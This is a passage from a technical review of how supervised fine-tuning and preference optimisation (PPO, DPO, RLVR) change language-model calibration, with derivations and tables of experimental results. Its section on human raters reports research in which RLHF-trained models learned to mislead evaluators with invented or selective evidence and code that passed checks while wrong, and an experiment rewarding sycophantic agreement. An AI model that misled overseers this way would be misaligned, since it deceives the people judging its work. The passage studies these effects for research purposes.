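Supervised fine-tuning sometimes improves calibration. In the SuperHF experiment, it cut calibration error on MMLU from 0.0212 to 0.0081, and PPO then raised the error by a much smaller amount. Zhu and colleagues also found better calibration on MMLU after training the same base model for one pass through the OpenAssistant data. Brief instruction tuning may help a base model of this size handle the exam format before longer training makes it overconfident.

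Nakkiran and colleagues found the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues had reported about the preference stage. They compared the base Mistral-7B model with a version given supervised fine-tuning and a version given both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

They measured confidence as sampled agreement over 50 answers per question, not as the probability of an answer letter. They calculated calibration error with SmoothECE, a variant of ECE that replaces the bins with a smooth curve. All three models answered at the same temperature and with five worked examples in the prompt, so neither setting can explain the difference. But the result doesn't directly contradict Zhu and colleagues' result, since the two studies measured different kinds of confidence. The studies also used different base models and preference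 methods.

The same researchers ran more than 650 experiments on models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, using mathematics problems and factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without first writing out their reasoning. Many of the tuned models were not, and were typically overconfident. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, however, tuned models that wrote out their reasoning were underconfident. Their most common final answer was right more often than the agreement among samples implied.

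In the abstract of their 2025 preprint, the researchers blamed "RL instruction-tuning" for the loss of calibration. In the 2026 ICLR version, they blamed "instruction-tuning procedures". The second wording is safer, because DPO isn't reinforcement learning and most of the tuned models in the larger survey had been through several kinds of training. But it also covers supervised fine-tuning, which did much less harm than DPO in the Mistral comparison, the only one that tested the two stages separately.

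An experiment in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) comes closer than the Mistral comparison to isolating the effect of the training objective. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on identical data with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or DPO. The supervised copy was well calibrated, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. New questions in the preference stage could explain the difference in the Mistral comparison, but they can't explain it here because the data were the same.

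The design also rules out a human preference for confident tone as the cause. On the classification tasks, each DPO pair set the correct label against a randomly chosen wrong one. On GSM8K and TriviaQA, each pair set the correct answer against an empty reply. DPO can therefore damage calibration even when the preferred answer is always correct.

The good result for supervised training is harder to generalise. The copy learned from correct answers to the same kinds of question the researchers then tested it on, including those in GSM8K and TriviaQA. Ordinary instruction tuning teaches a model to imitate example replies to many kinds of request, few of which resemble exam questions. The starting model had also been fully post-trained and was already overconfident. In one confidence bin on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, its average confidence was 94% and its accuracy 55%. The experiment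 therefore shows how each objective affects a finished chat model, and the first round of tuning on a base model might have different effects.

These results suggest that neither supervised fine-tuning nor preference optimisation alone explains the loss of calibration. The effect of supervised fine-tuning depends on the data and the length of training. It ranged from a clear improvement to the largest harm that Zhu and colleagues observed. Preference optimisation made calibration worse in the Mistral and Qwen experiments, and slightly worse in the SuperHF experiment when the model started from instruction tuning. The two cases where PPO did no harm were a LoRA run with an unreported gain in reward and a run that didn't significantly raise the reward. Weak training is therefore a plausible explanation for the lack of harm, but testing it would require several PPO runs from one checkpoint,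 with calibration measured as the reward rises.

None of these experiments shows how much each training stage contributed to the large increases in the six open models. Researchers could use the public checkpoints of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 to measure answer probabilities and sampled agreement on the same questions after each stage, including RLVR, which the 2022 and 2023 studies didn't cover.

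## Why optimising a reward distorts probabilities

In *Know When You're Wrong*, reinforcement learning and DPO made Qwen3-4B-Instruct's calibration worse, while supervised fine-tuning on the same data left the model well calibrated. The explanation therefore has to start with what each method optimises.

### Log loss and expected reward

Suppose a model can't tell apart the questions in a large group. Each question has two possible answers, A and B, and A is right on 70% of the questions. The model gives A the same probability, $p$, on every question.

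Next-token training on the right answers minimises the log loss, which averages

$$L(p) = -0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p).$$

The loss is lowest at $p=0.7$, the true frequency, where it is 0.61. It rises to 0.76 at $p=0.9$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1, because the model then gives almost no probability to an answer that is right 30% of the time.

Now suppose that the model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is

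$$R(p) = 0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p,$$

which is a straight line with its highest point at $p=1$. Moving from 70% to 90% raises the expected reward from 0.58 to 0.66, although it makes the log loss worse.

A much smaller lead has the same result. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of two answers, one preferred by 51% of people and the other by 49%. Even if a reward model reflects this split accurately, a language model that maximises its score gives only the majority's answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, likewise argue that the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several texts if they tie. They add that neither a perfect reward nor a perfect search for good texts would prevent this.

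The link between log loss and calibration holds beyond the two-answer case, with some conditions. Nakkiran and colleagues imagine a base model that is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. It could lower its loss by giving its favoured answer less probability on those questions, and they argue that pretraining should make such an easy improvement. But the model can adjust this way only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to arrive at each answer, so they did not expect base models to be calibrated when the models write out their reasoning first.

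*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler version of the argument. Suppose the probability of every text that the model rates above some threshold is multiplied by the same factor, and all probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1. At a factor of 1, the slope of the loss equals, in size, the gap between the total probability the model gives these texts and their share of the training distribution. If there is a gap, a slightly different factor would lower the loss, so training hasn't finished. This checks calibration at a single threshold, which is a weaker requirement than a low ECE.

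### The penalised objective and its optimum

RLHF doesn't maximise reward alone, because developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For a given prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the starting model's probability of answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ the new model's, and $r(y)$ the reward. The objective to maximise is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

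The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new model from the starting one. It is zero if the two models assign every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise.

Lambert derives the optimum by rewriting this objective as a single divergence. Define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Putting this into the objective cancels $\pi_0$ and leaves

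$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on the new model. The sum is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, so the objective is highest when the two are equal. The optimal probability of an answer is therefore proportional to its old probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$.

The new odds between answers A and B are the old odds multiplied by $\exp((r_A-r_B)/\beta)$. Two answers with the same reward keep their old odds. If A's reward is one point higher and $\beta$ is 1, the odds grow by a factor of 2.7, and a 70/30 split becomes 86/14. If $\beta$ is 0.1, they grow by a factor of about 22,000, and B's probability falls almost to zero.

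DPO has the same optimum, provided that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Its loss for a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_0(y_c)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_0(y_r)}\right), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The expression in brackets is the difference between two rewards, written as in the derivation above, with the $\beta\log Z$ terms cancelling. As *Know When You're Wrong* points out, DPO minimises the log loss of predicting which answer people prefer, and matching those preferences doesn't calibrate the probabilities of the answers themselves. If 70% of people prefer A to B, the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by $(7/3)^{1/\beta}$, which is about 4,800 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

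When one kind of answer wins every comparison, the penalty no longer limits the gap. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap is optimal at any $\beta$. This applies to the pairs in the Qwen experiment that set a correct answer against an empty reply.

### Sharpening and an unrelated bonus

Whether an ordinary temperature adjustment can repair the distortion depends on how the reward varies between answers. If the reward is a multiple of the log of the starting probability, $r(y)=c\log\pi_0(y)$, the optimum is proportional to $\pi_0(y)^{1+c/\beta}$, which only sharpens the starting distribution.

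A reward could take roughly this form for at least two reasons. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that annotators systematically prefer familiar text, which also tends to have a high probability under a base model. Xiao and colleagues show that distortion can arise even without such a bias, from a reward model that represents human preferences perfectly. If 70% of people would choose A and the starting model already gives A 70%, using the log of the human shares as the reward counts the same preference twice. With $\beta$ at 1, the probabilities are squared and A ends up with 84% after rescaling, and with $\beta$ at two thirds, they are raised to the power 2.5.

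Suppose the starting model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and is calibrated, so A is right 70% of the time and B 30%. Raising these probabilities to the power 2.5 and renormalising changes them to 89% and 11%. A randomly sampled answer was right with probability $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3$, or 58%, before this sharpening, and is right about 66% of the time afterwards because the model gives the better answer more often. This helps anyone who samples one answer, but the model now assigns 89% to an answer that is still right only 70% of the time, and its log loss has risen from 0.61 to 0.75. Setting the temperature to 2.5 reverses the sharpening, which restores the original probabilities and the 58% accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues used this same temperature to remove most of the miscalibration in their RLHF models.

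Suppose instead that the reward favours one answer for a reason unrelated to truth, such as its position in the list, and that this adds 1 to the answer's log-odds. This multiplies the odds by 2.7, whatever the starting probability.

| Calibrated probability | After the bonus | After the bonus, at temperature 2 | Temperature that would restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 62% | None |
| 70% | 86% | 72% | 2.18 |
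| 90% | 96% | 83% | 1.46 |

No single temperature corrects all three probabilities. At temperature 2, the lowest is still too high and the highest is now too low. Raising the temperature further can bring the 73% closer to 50% but never all the way, because the more likely option stays more likely at any finite temperature.

The bonus can also change which answer the model gives. If the favoured answer started with a probability of 30%, the bonus raises it to 54% and makes it the model's top choice, although it is right only 30% of the time. Someone who knew which answer had received the bonus could subtract it, but users usually don't know.

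Real models show signs of sharpening. *Know When You're Wrong* tested five post-trained models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 families on seven tasks. When the models were miscalibrated, their confidence typically fell towards zero where accuracy was low and jumped to nearly one once accuracy passed a certain point.

### Concentration on a few continuations

Sharpening also occurs in ordinary text. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with versions tuned with RLHF or DPO. When the tuned models continued their own writing, their most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models.

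The researchers also sampled 100 replies to each of 80 short prompts. On average, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60% of a tuned model's replies to a prompt. Many replies contained the same long phrases in the same order, with different text in between. Li and colleagues call these phrases "anchor spans". The base models' replies did not share this structure, even though the researchers had sampled them more restrictively to make the overall variety of phrases similar.

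A lower temperature can't fully explain the distortion. It would sharpen the probabilities everywhere, but on text written by people the tuned models spread small probabilities over slightly more tokens than the base models did. The tuned models were also worse at predicting human text in all the collections tested, including chat data similar to their training data. They were still worse after further next-token training on those collections.

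Li and colleagues suggest that the concentration may be useful because a model that can predict its own next few sentences can plan a long answer. An assistant may therefore have to give up some accuracy in predicting other people's text. This is a hypothesis, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of preference training from those of the supervised stage before it.

A model can concentrate its probability on one wording without being overconfident about facts. It could begin every reply with "The capital of Australia is" and still assign calibrated probabilities to Canberra and Sydney. High token probabilities across a whole reply are therefore weak evidence of miscalibration.

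### Does preference optimisation have to harm calibration?

The mathematics above suggests an argument that the harm is unavoidable:

1. Log loss makes a base model's confidence match its accuracy.
2. Preference optimisation has a different optimum, where probabilities also depend on reward.
3. The reward carries no information about how probable an answer should be.
4. Training moves the model far enough towards this optimum to make a noticeable difference.
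5. Therefore, the model's confidence will no longer match its accuracy.

The premise about base models is reasonably well supported for direct answers to questions. The premise about the optimum follows from the derivation, but it shows only that the probabilities will change, not that they will become miscalibrated. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that whether the optimum is less varied than human responses depends on the reward, the starting model and the human responses.

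**A strong penalty** is the most direct way to avoid distorting the probabilities. If $\beta$ is 10 and the rewards differ by one point, 70% becomes only 72%. But it also prevents most of the improvement the developers wanted. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure towards a single outcome comes from expected reward itself, so the penalty only counteracts it and needs careful tuning.

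*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the starting model gives every option nonzero probability, so does the penalised optimum, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. This guarantee is too weak for calibration, because a model that turns 70/30 into 99.9/0.1 still satisfies it.

Training can also produce a worse distribution than the formula implies. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained very simple models, where each token depends only on the one before, to produce valid sequences. With $\beta$ at 0.02, 99.6% of the output was valid, but its average entropy, a measure of variety, fell to 0.23, where zero means the same output every time. The formula's optimum keeps the original odds between equally valid sequences, but models this simple couldn't represent it, and after training they produced only a narrow set of valid sequences.

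Rewards that track correctness may carry information about probability, contrary to the premise that rewards carry none. Korbak and colleagues interpret the optimal policy as a Bayesian update, with $\pi_0$ as the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence. Such an update preserves calibration if the evidence is properly weighted.

Suppose a checker picks the right answer, A or B, 80% of the time, independently of the model. Its verdict should multiply or divide the model's odds for A by 4. If the model starts at 70% for A, it should move to 90% when the checker picks A and to 37% when it picks B. Penalised training gives these numbers when the difference in reward divided by $\beta$ equals $\log 4$. Halving $\beta$ makes the factor 16, and the model moves to 97% or 13%, which is too far in both directions. The model therefore stays calibrated only if $\beta$ matches the reliability of the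 reward, and developers normally choose $\beta$ for other reasons.

Even a perfectly reliable reward doesn't remove the problem, because the model has to answer new questions without it. In the group of questions that the model can't tell apart, A earns an average reward of 0.7 and B earns 0.3, so the optimum multiplies the odds of A over B by $\exp(0.4/\beta)$, even though every individual reward was correct. With $\beta$ at 0.3, calibrated probabilities of 60%, 70% and 90% rise to about 75%, 90% and 99%. A temperature of 2.5 brings them back to 61%, 71% and 87%. A reward for correctness can therefore produce almost pure sharpening, which a single temperature can nearly undo. This would explain how DPO and reinforcement learning damaged Qwen's calibration even when the preferred answers were right. The same reasoning applies to RLVR.

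**Rewards that score confidence** avoid the problem by making calibration part of the goal. Suppose the model states its confidence in each answer and receives a reward of 1 minus the Brier score. If an answer is right 70% of the time, stating 70% gives an average reward of 0.79, while stating 100% gives only 0.70. Maximising expected reward therefore favours stating the true probability. This calibrates the model's stated confidence, but its answer probabilities may still be too sharp.

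GLM4-9B may be a counterexample. In *Know When You're Wrong*, its ECE on the four classification tasks was between 0.016 and 0.086, compared with 0.132 to 0.196 for Qwen3 4B. The paper notes that nearly all modern models finish training with reinforcement learning. If GLM4-9B did too, such training doesn't always leave answer probabilities badly calibrated. But when the model judged its own answers to open-ended questions, its ECE was between 0.137 and 0.315.

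The argument therefore does not prove that harm is inevitable, but it does show that nothing in ordinary preference optimisation keeps probabilities at their calibrated values. When the penalty is weak, even a small difference in average reward can change them greatly.

### Rewards for guessing

Kalai and colleagues also argue that the way people grade models rewards guessing. Under binary grading, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty.

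"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that nine of ten popular benchmarks use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit. The paper's explanation is partly social, because developers compete on these benchmarks and so have reason to train models that guess.

The formula for the optimum shows what happens if a training reward has the same form. Suppose a model says "I don't know" half the time and otherwise gives an answer with a 20% chance of being right. The answer's average reward is 0.2, and the reward for abstaining is 0. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the model will abstain only about 12% of the time after training.

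Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, which is nine points at a threshold of 90%. An answer that is right with probability $p$ then has an expected score of $p-(1-p)\,t/(1-t)$, which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$.

This argument explains overconfident behaviour better than it explains miscalibrated probabilities. A model could assign its guess a 20% probability relative to other guesses, exactly matching its chance of being right, and still never abstain. Whether RLHF rewards guessing in the same way depends on how labellers react to "I don't know", which benchmark rules can't show.

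Kalai and colleagues also show that calibration leads to errors in base models. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a base model to make up at least 20% of birthdays. A model that answered only from a reliable database and otherwise said "I don't know" would make no such errors, but its probabilities wouldn't match the training text. Losing this kind of calibration can therefore be an improvement.

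### A test of sycophantic rewards

If the harm depends on what is rewarded, a reward for agreeing with the user, right or wrong, should be especially harmful. Sahoo (2026) tested this in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* by training Qwen3-8B with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. The model gained a point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, lost a point for contradicting it, and received 0.2 points for hedging. It could also earn up to half a point for confident language. A control model had supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 correctly answered trivia questions.

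Sahoo then measured the probabilities of the answer letters on 1,000 MMLU questions.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 55.6% | 0.097 |
| Supervised control | 53.9% | 0.099 |
| Sycophantic GRPO | 54.9% | 0.103 |

The 0.006 increase over the original model was not statistically significant ($p=0.38$), so the experiment did not show the "collapse" in the paper's title. Sahoo also fitted a correction more flexible than temperature scaling, which left an error of 0.042 in the sycophantic model, 0.037 in the control and 0.060 in the original model. Sahoo interprets the sycophantic model's slightly higher error than the control's as lasting damage from the reward, but the comparison gives little support to this interpretation because the original model had the most error.

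The null result also leaves open whether sycophantic rewards distort probabilities. The "base" model seems to have had instruction tuning already, and before training it corrected the planted error in two of three sample prompts. Training lasted 750 steps, and Sahoo suggests that longer or stronger training would have a larger effect. The reward applied to prompts that contained a wrong claim, which MMLU questions ordinarily don't, so the experiment tested whether learning to agree with false claims affects answer probabilities on ordinary exam questions. Measuring the same probabilities with a user's wrong answer in the prompt would test the reward's effect on the kind of prompt used in training.

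## Confidence stated in words

Sahoo's sycophantic reward also favored confident language, but the test measured the probabilities of answer letters, so it could not show whether the model had learned to sound more certain. Stated confidence needs its own tests because it is part of the reply. When a model writes "Confidence: 9", training can make the 9 more or less likely, as it can with any other token.

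A reward model receives only the text of a reply, so it can reward a stated confidence but not how well the language model assigns probabilities to answers. Suppose two replies give the same answer, but one adds "Confidence: 9" and the other "Confidence: 3". If the reward model scores the reply with the 9 higher, reinforcement learning will make the 9 more likely even when the answer is wrong.

Nothing ties the stated number to the answer probabilities either, as the Canberra example showed.

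### Stated confidence and sampled agreement compared

Early results were encouraging. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested five models trained with RLHF on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ (science exam questions) and all 817 from TruthfulQA. They asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. For comparison, they measured sampled agreement (which the paper calls the model's conditional probability) over ten answers to each question.

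| Model | TriviaQA: agreement / stated | SciQ: agreement / stated | TruthfulQA: agreement / stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 / 0.068 | 0.256 / 0.234 | 0.451 / 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 | 0.219 / 0.201 | 0.445 / 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 | 0.216 / 0.265 | 0.432 / 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 | 0.409 / 0.345 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 | 0.266 / 0.196 | 0.405 / 0.386 |

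Stated confidence had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 comparisons in the table. It was still far from calibrated on TruthfulQA, where GPT-4's ECE was 0.35.

Asking the model for four guesses with a probability for each, and keeping the most likely one, usually improved calibration further. It cut GPT-4's ECE on SciQ from 0.201 to 0.056. The idea comes from psychology, where people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. Adjusting the temperature of the single-guess confidences also lowered that ECE, to 0.084, which suggests that much of the error came from how the confidences were scaled. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering did not help.

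The wording of the request mattered about as much as the kind of confidence. When Tian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for its answer first and its confidence in a second turn, ECE on SciQ was 0.340, worse than when confidence was measured by agreement among sampled answers.

Stated confidence also wasn't always more useful when its ECE was lower. After temperature adjustment, Claude 1's Brier score on TriviaQA was 0.160 by stated confidence and 0.117 by sampled agreement, and Llama 2's was 0.186 and 0.156, so agreement predicted these models' errors better. The comparison may understate how well agreement works for the Claude models, because their default settings sampled only from the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 70%. This makes samples agree more often than sampling from the model's full probabilities would.

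These results do not show that RLHF improved stated confidence. The study included only one base model, Llama 2 70B, and compared its probabilities before and after RLHF, finding that their calibration generally got worse. The other results compare two kinds of confidence within the same finished model. The advantage of stated confidence also does not hold for all newer models. On SimpleQA, Wang and colleagues found it for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for GPT-5.4.

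### How reward models score a stated number

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared stated confidence before and after preference training. They asked models to answer CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Supervised versions of Llama 3 8B and Tülu 2 7B gave a fairly wide range of ratings. After preference training, with PPO for Llama and DPO for Tülu, most ratings were near the top of the scale.

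To look for a cause, the researchers tested reward models on RewardBench, which contains nearly 3,000 pairs of answers, one better than the other. They added an instruction to state a confidence level and then attached random numbers to the answers, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and 0 to 3 for low. In some tests, the two answers were identical except for the number. In another, the worse answer had the high number and the better answer had the low one.

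| Reward model | Worse answer wins, no numbers | High number wins, same better answer | High number wins, same worse answer | Worse answer with high number beats better answer with low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 8% | 97% | 87% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | 17% | 97% | 94% | 52% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 25% | 60% | 59% | 36% |

A reward model should give a good answer a higher score when it comes with high confidence, and a bad answer a lower one. But ArmoRM, a reward model built for PPO, gave worse answers a higher score when they came with high confidence in 87% of cases. A high confidence number was often enough to reverse its choice between a good answer and a bad one. The bias was much weaker in the Tülu model, a DPO model acting as its own reward model.

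The reward models' bias in these results may be partly reasonable. The instruction asked for confidence that the answer was "accurate or helpful", so a low number would normally be evidence of a bad answer, and the reward models could not detect that these numbers were random. Leng and colleagues also repeated the tests without the instruction on several reward models and found the same bias in a weaker form, so its size depends on whether the prompt gives the number a meaning.

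### What PPO does with the bias

If high numbers receive extra reward on every question, PPO will raise their probability on every question. With the penalty weight $\beta$ at 0.01, its initial value in the Llama run, a reward advantage of only 0.02 points would multiply the odds of the higher number by about 7 at the optimum.

Leng and colleagues trained supervised versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 20,480 prompts. In the ordinary PPO run, no prompts included a request for the model's confidence. In a second run with the same reward model, they added this request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. They tested both models on six datasets, with and without step-by-step reasoning, for 24 comparisons with the supervised versions.

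Ordinary PPO lowered ECE in 13 of the 24 comparisons, mostly for Llama, so their figures don't support their general claim that it made calibration worse. ECE fell mainly because accuracy usually rose. Adding ECE to accuracy gives an estimate of average confidence, which is somewhat too high if the model isn't overconfident in every bin. By this estimate, stated confidence rose in all 24 comparisons, but by only about one percentage point on average.

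Training with the confidence request affected Llama much more than Mistral. Llama's estimated average confidence was 94% after supervised training, 95% after ordinary PPO and 99% after PPO with the request, while Mistral's was 95%, 96% and 97%. On GSM8K without reasoning, Llama's estimated average confidence reached 100% and its AUROC was exactly 0.5, as it would be if the model rated its confidence in every answer as 10.

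This difference supports the proposed mechanism, because a reward model can favour high numbers only if the replies contain numbers. The bias therefore cannot have worked this way in ordinary PPO, so the small increase there needs another explanation, such as a general shift towards more assertive replies.

### PPO-M and PPO-C

Leng and colleagues propose two remedies, one for the reward model and one for the calculation of the reward.

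PPO-M corrects the reward model before PPO begins. The researchers took pairs of answers from 12 public preference datasets and, where the data included quality scores, kept only pairs with a clear difference. They gave both answers in each pair a random high number and a random low one, which made four versions. They then trained an existing reward model to minimise

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(c,h)-R(c,l)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(R(r,l)-R(r,h)\bigr),$$

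where $R$ is the score, $c$ the better answer, $r$ the worse one, and $h$ and $l$ the high and low numbers. The loss falls when high confidence raises the score of the better answer and lowers the score of the worse one.

After this training, the Llama reward model scored worse answers higher with a high confidence score attached than with a low one in 38% of cases, down from 94%. When no confidence scores were attached, it still scored the better answer higher about as often as before. PPO then ran as usual with the corrected reward model, and a quarter of the single-turn prompts included a request for a confidence score.

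PPO-C leaves the reward model unchanged. When a reply includes a confidence, the training program removes it and obtains a score $\hat r$ for the answer alone. It also keeps a running average $\Delta$ of these scores, updated with a weight of 10% for each new batch. If $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\Delta)(s-0.5).$$

If the running average is 1, an answer that scores 2 gets a reward of 2.8 at 90% stated confidence and 1.4 at 20%. An answer that scores 0 gets −0.8 at 90% and 0.6 at 20%. High confidence therefore raises the reward only when the answer scores above the average.

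Neither method requires knowing which answers are correct. This makes both easy to apply, but it also means they teach the model to be confident in answers that people or reward models like. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning. Its last numerical column estimates average stated confidence as accuracy plus ECE.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated stated confidence |
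|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 54.8% | 0.437 | 98.5% |
| Ordinary PPO | 73.9% | 0.257 | 99.6% |
| PPO with confidence request | 74.3% | 0.255 | 99.8% |
| PPO-M | 77.0% | 0.191 | 96.1% |
| PPO-C | 76.4% | 0.155 | 91.8% |

Leng and colleagues highlight that PPO-M reduced ECE here by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. Both figures are relative to PPO with the confidence request, not ordinary PPO. Higher accuracy explains 2.73 points of the ECE reduction, and lower stated confidence explains the remaining 3.7. The PPO-M model's stated confidence was still about 96%, while its accuracy was 77%.

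PPO-M had a lower ECE than ordinary PPO in 23 of the 24 comparisons, and PPO-C had a lower ECE in all 24. Confidence still separated correct from incorrect answers poorly, with no AUROC above 0.70 for either method, so most of the improvement came from lowering confidence overall.

PPO-C probably wouldn't produce full calibration even with longer training, because its reward is linear in the stated confidence $s$. Suppose the model can't distinguish between answers in a group where 70% score one point above the running average and 30% score one point below. The expected bonus is then $0.8(s-0.5)$, which is highest when the model states 100% confidence. PPO-M has a similar problem because its loss only ranks high stated confidence against low. Unlike a reward based on the Brier score, it doesn't make 70% the best confidence to state for an answer that is right 70% of the time.

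When Leng and colleagues strengthened the correction in PPO-C by raising its multiplier from 0.5 to 2, Llama's ECE without reasoning fell on all six datasets, but its score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, also fell slightly, from 8.03 to 7.87. Combining PPO-M with PPO-C worked no better than using only one of them.

### Approval and correctness in human raters

Reward models learn from human comparisons, and people may favour answers with an assertive tone. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) as evidence that people approve flawed answers when these are assertive. It cites other work as evidence of a similar weakness for long or sycophantic answers.

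Their own experiment tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. For question answering, they used a supervised version of Llama 2 7B and passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers to a question about the passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For programming, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

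The researchers then trained the models with PPO. For question answering, they used one reward model trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, and another trained on people's judgements of this task. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed just the two simplest tests, to imitate how the students checked programs.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
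|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Under the general reward, evaluators did little better than chance at choosing between the two answers, and under the task-specific reward they did worse. They spent as much time on the new outputs as on the old ones, so they hadn't become careless. The figures for wrong outputs cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model improved and its errors misled people far less often.

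These results are strong evidence that optimising for approval can increase approval without increasing correctness, at least with small models and raters under time pressure. They are weaker evidence about confidence, because Wen and colleagues recorded how confident the evaluators were but didn't measure the model's stated confidence or vary how assertive it sounded. The evaluators' comments point to invented or selective evidence, more consistent arguments and subtler fallacies. In programming, the trained model wrote incorrect code that passed the students' own tests.

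Raters also judge one reply at a time, and a single reply can't show whether a model is calibrated. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, blame confident errors, among other failures, on training and judging each response separately. Separate scoring can't be the whole problem, because the Brier score is also computed one answer at a time and still rewards honest probabilities. But computing it requires knowing whether the answer was right, which raters often don't know.

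### From a taste for confidence to overconfident models

Raters' preference for confident answers may not be why RLHF makes models overconfident. The weakest part of that explanation is the link between raters and reward models. According to Leng and colleagues, preference datasets generally contain no stated confidence scores, so reward models are unlikely to have learned to favour high scores such as 9 from raters' reactions to them. The reward models may instead have generalised from raters' reactions to an assertive tone, or they may treat the number as a grade for the answer. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing raters the same right and wrong answers with and without hedging, then testing whether a reward model trained on their choices favours high numbers.

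Preference training doesn't always raise stated confidence. As a control for their DPO remedy, Leng and colleagues took a Mistral model already trained with DPO and gave it another round of ordinary DPO, using the better and worse answers they had collected for PPO-M. Its estimated confidence fell by 5 to 9 points on every dataset. On TruthfulQA without reasoning, its ECE fell from 0.291 to 0.212, while a version that also compared high and low confidence scores, as PPO-M does, reached 0.104. The same control hardly changed Llama's confidence. The effect of preference training on stated confidence depends on the data and the starting model, even when the objective is the same.

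Much of the overconfidence was present before the preference stage. On GSM8K without reasoning, the supervised Llama model answered 12% of the questions correctly, but its stated confidence was about 98%. PPO can't have caused that, although the model could have learned overconfidence during supervised training if the example answers came from models that had already had preference training.

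## Restoring calibration, and what the repairs reveal

Preference training can make a model overconfident in two ways. It may erase the model's information about which answers are doubtful, so that right and wrong answers get the same confidence. Or it may raise all the confidences while keeping those for right answers mostly above those for wrong ones. Rescaling can correct only the second problem, because it can't restore lost information.

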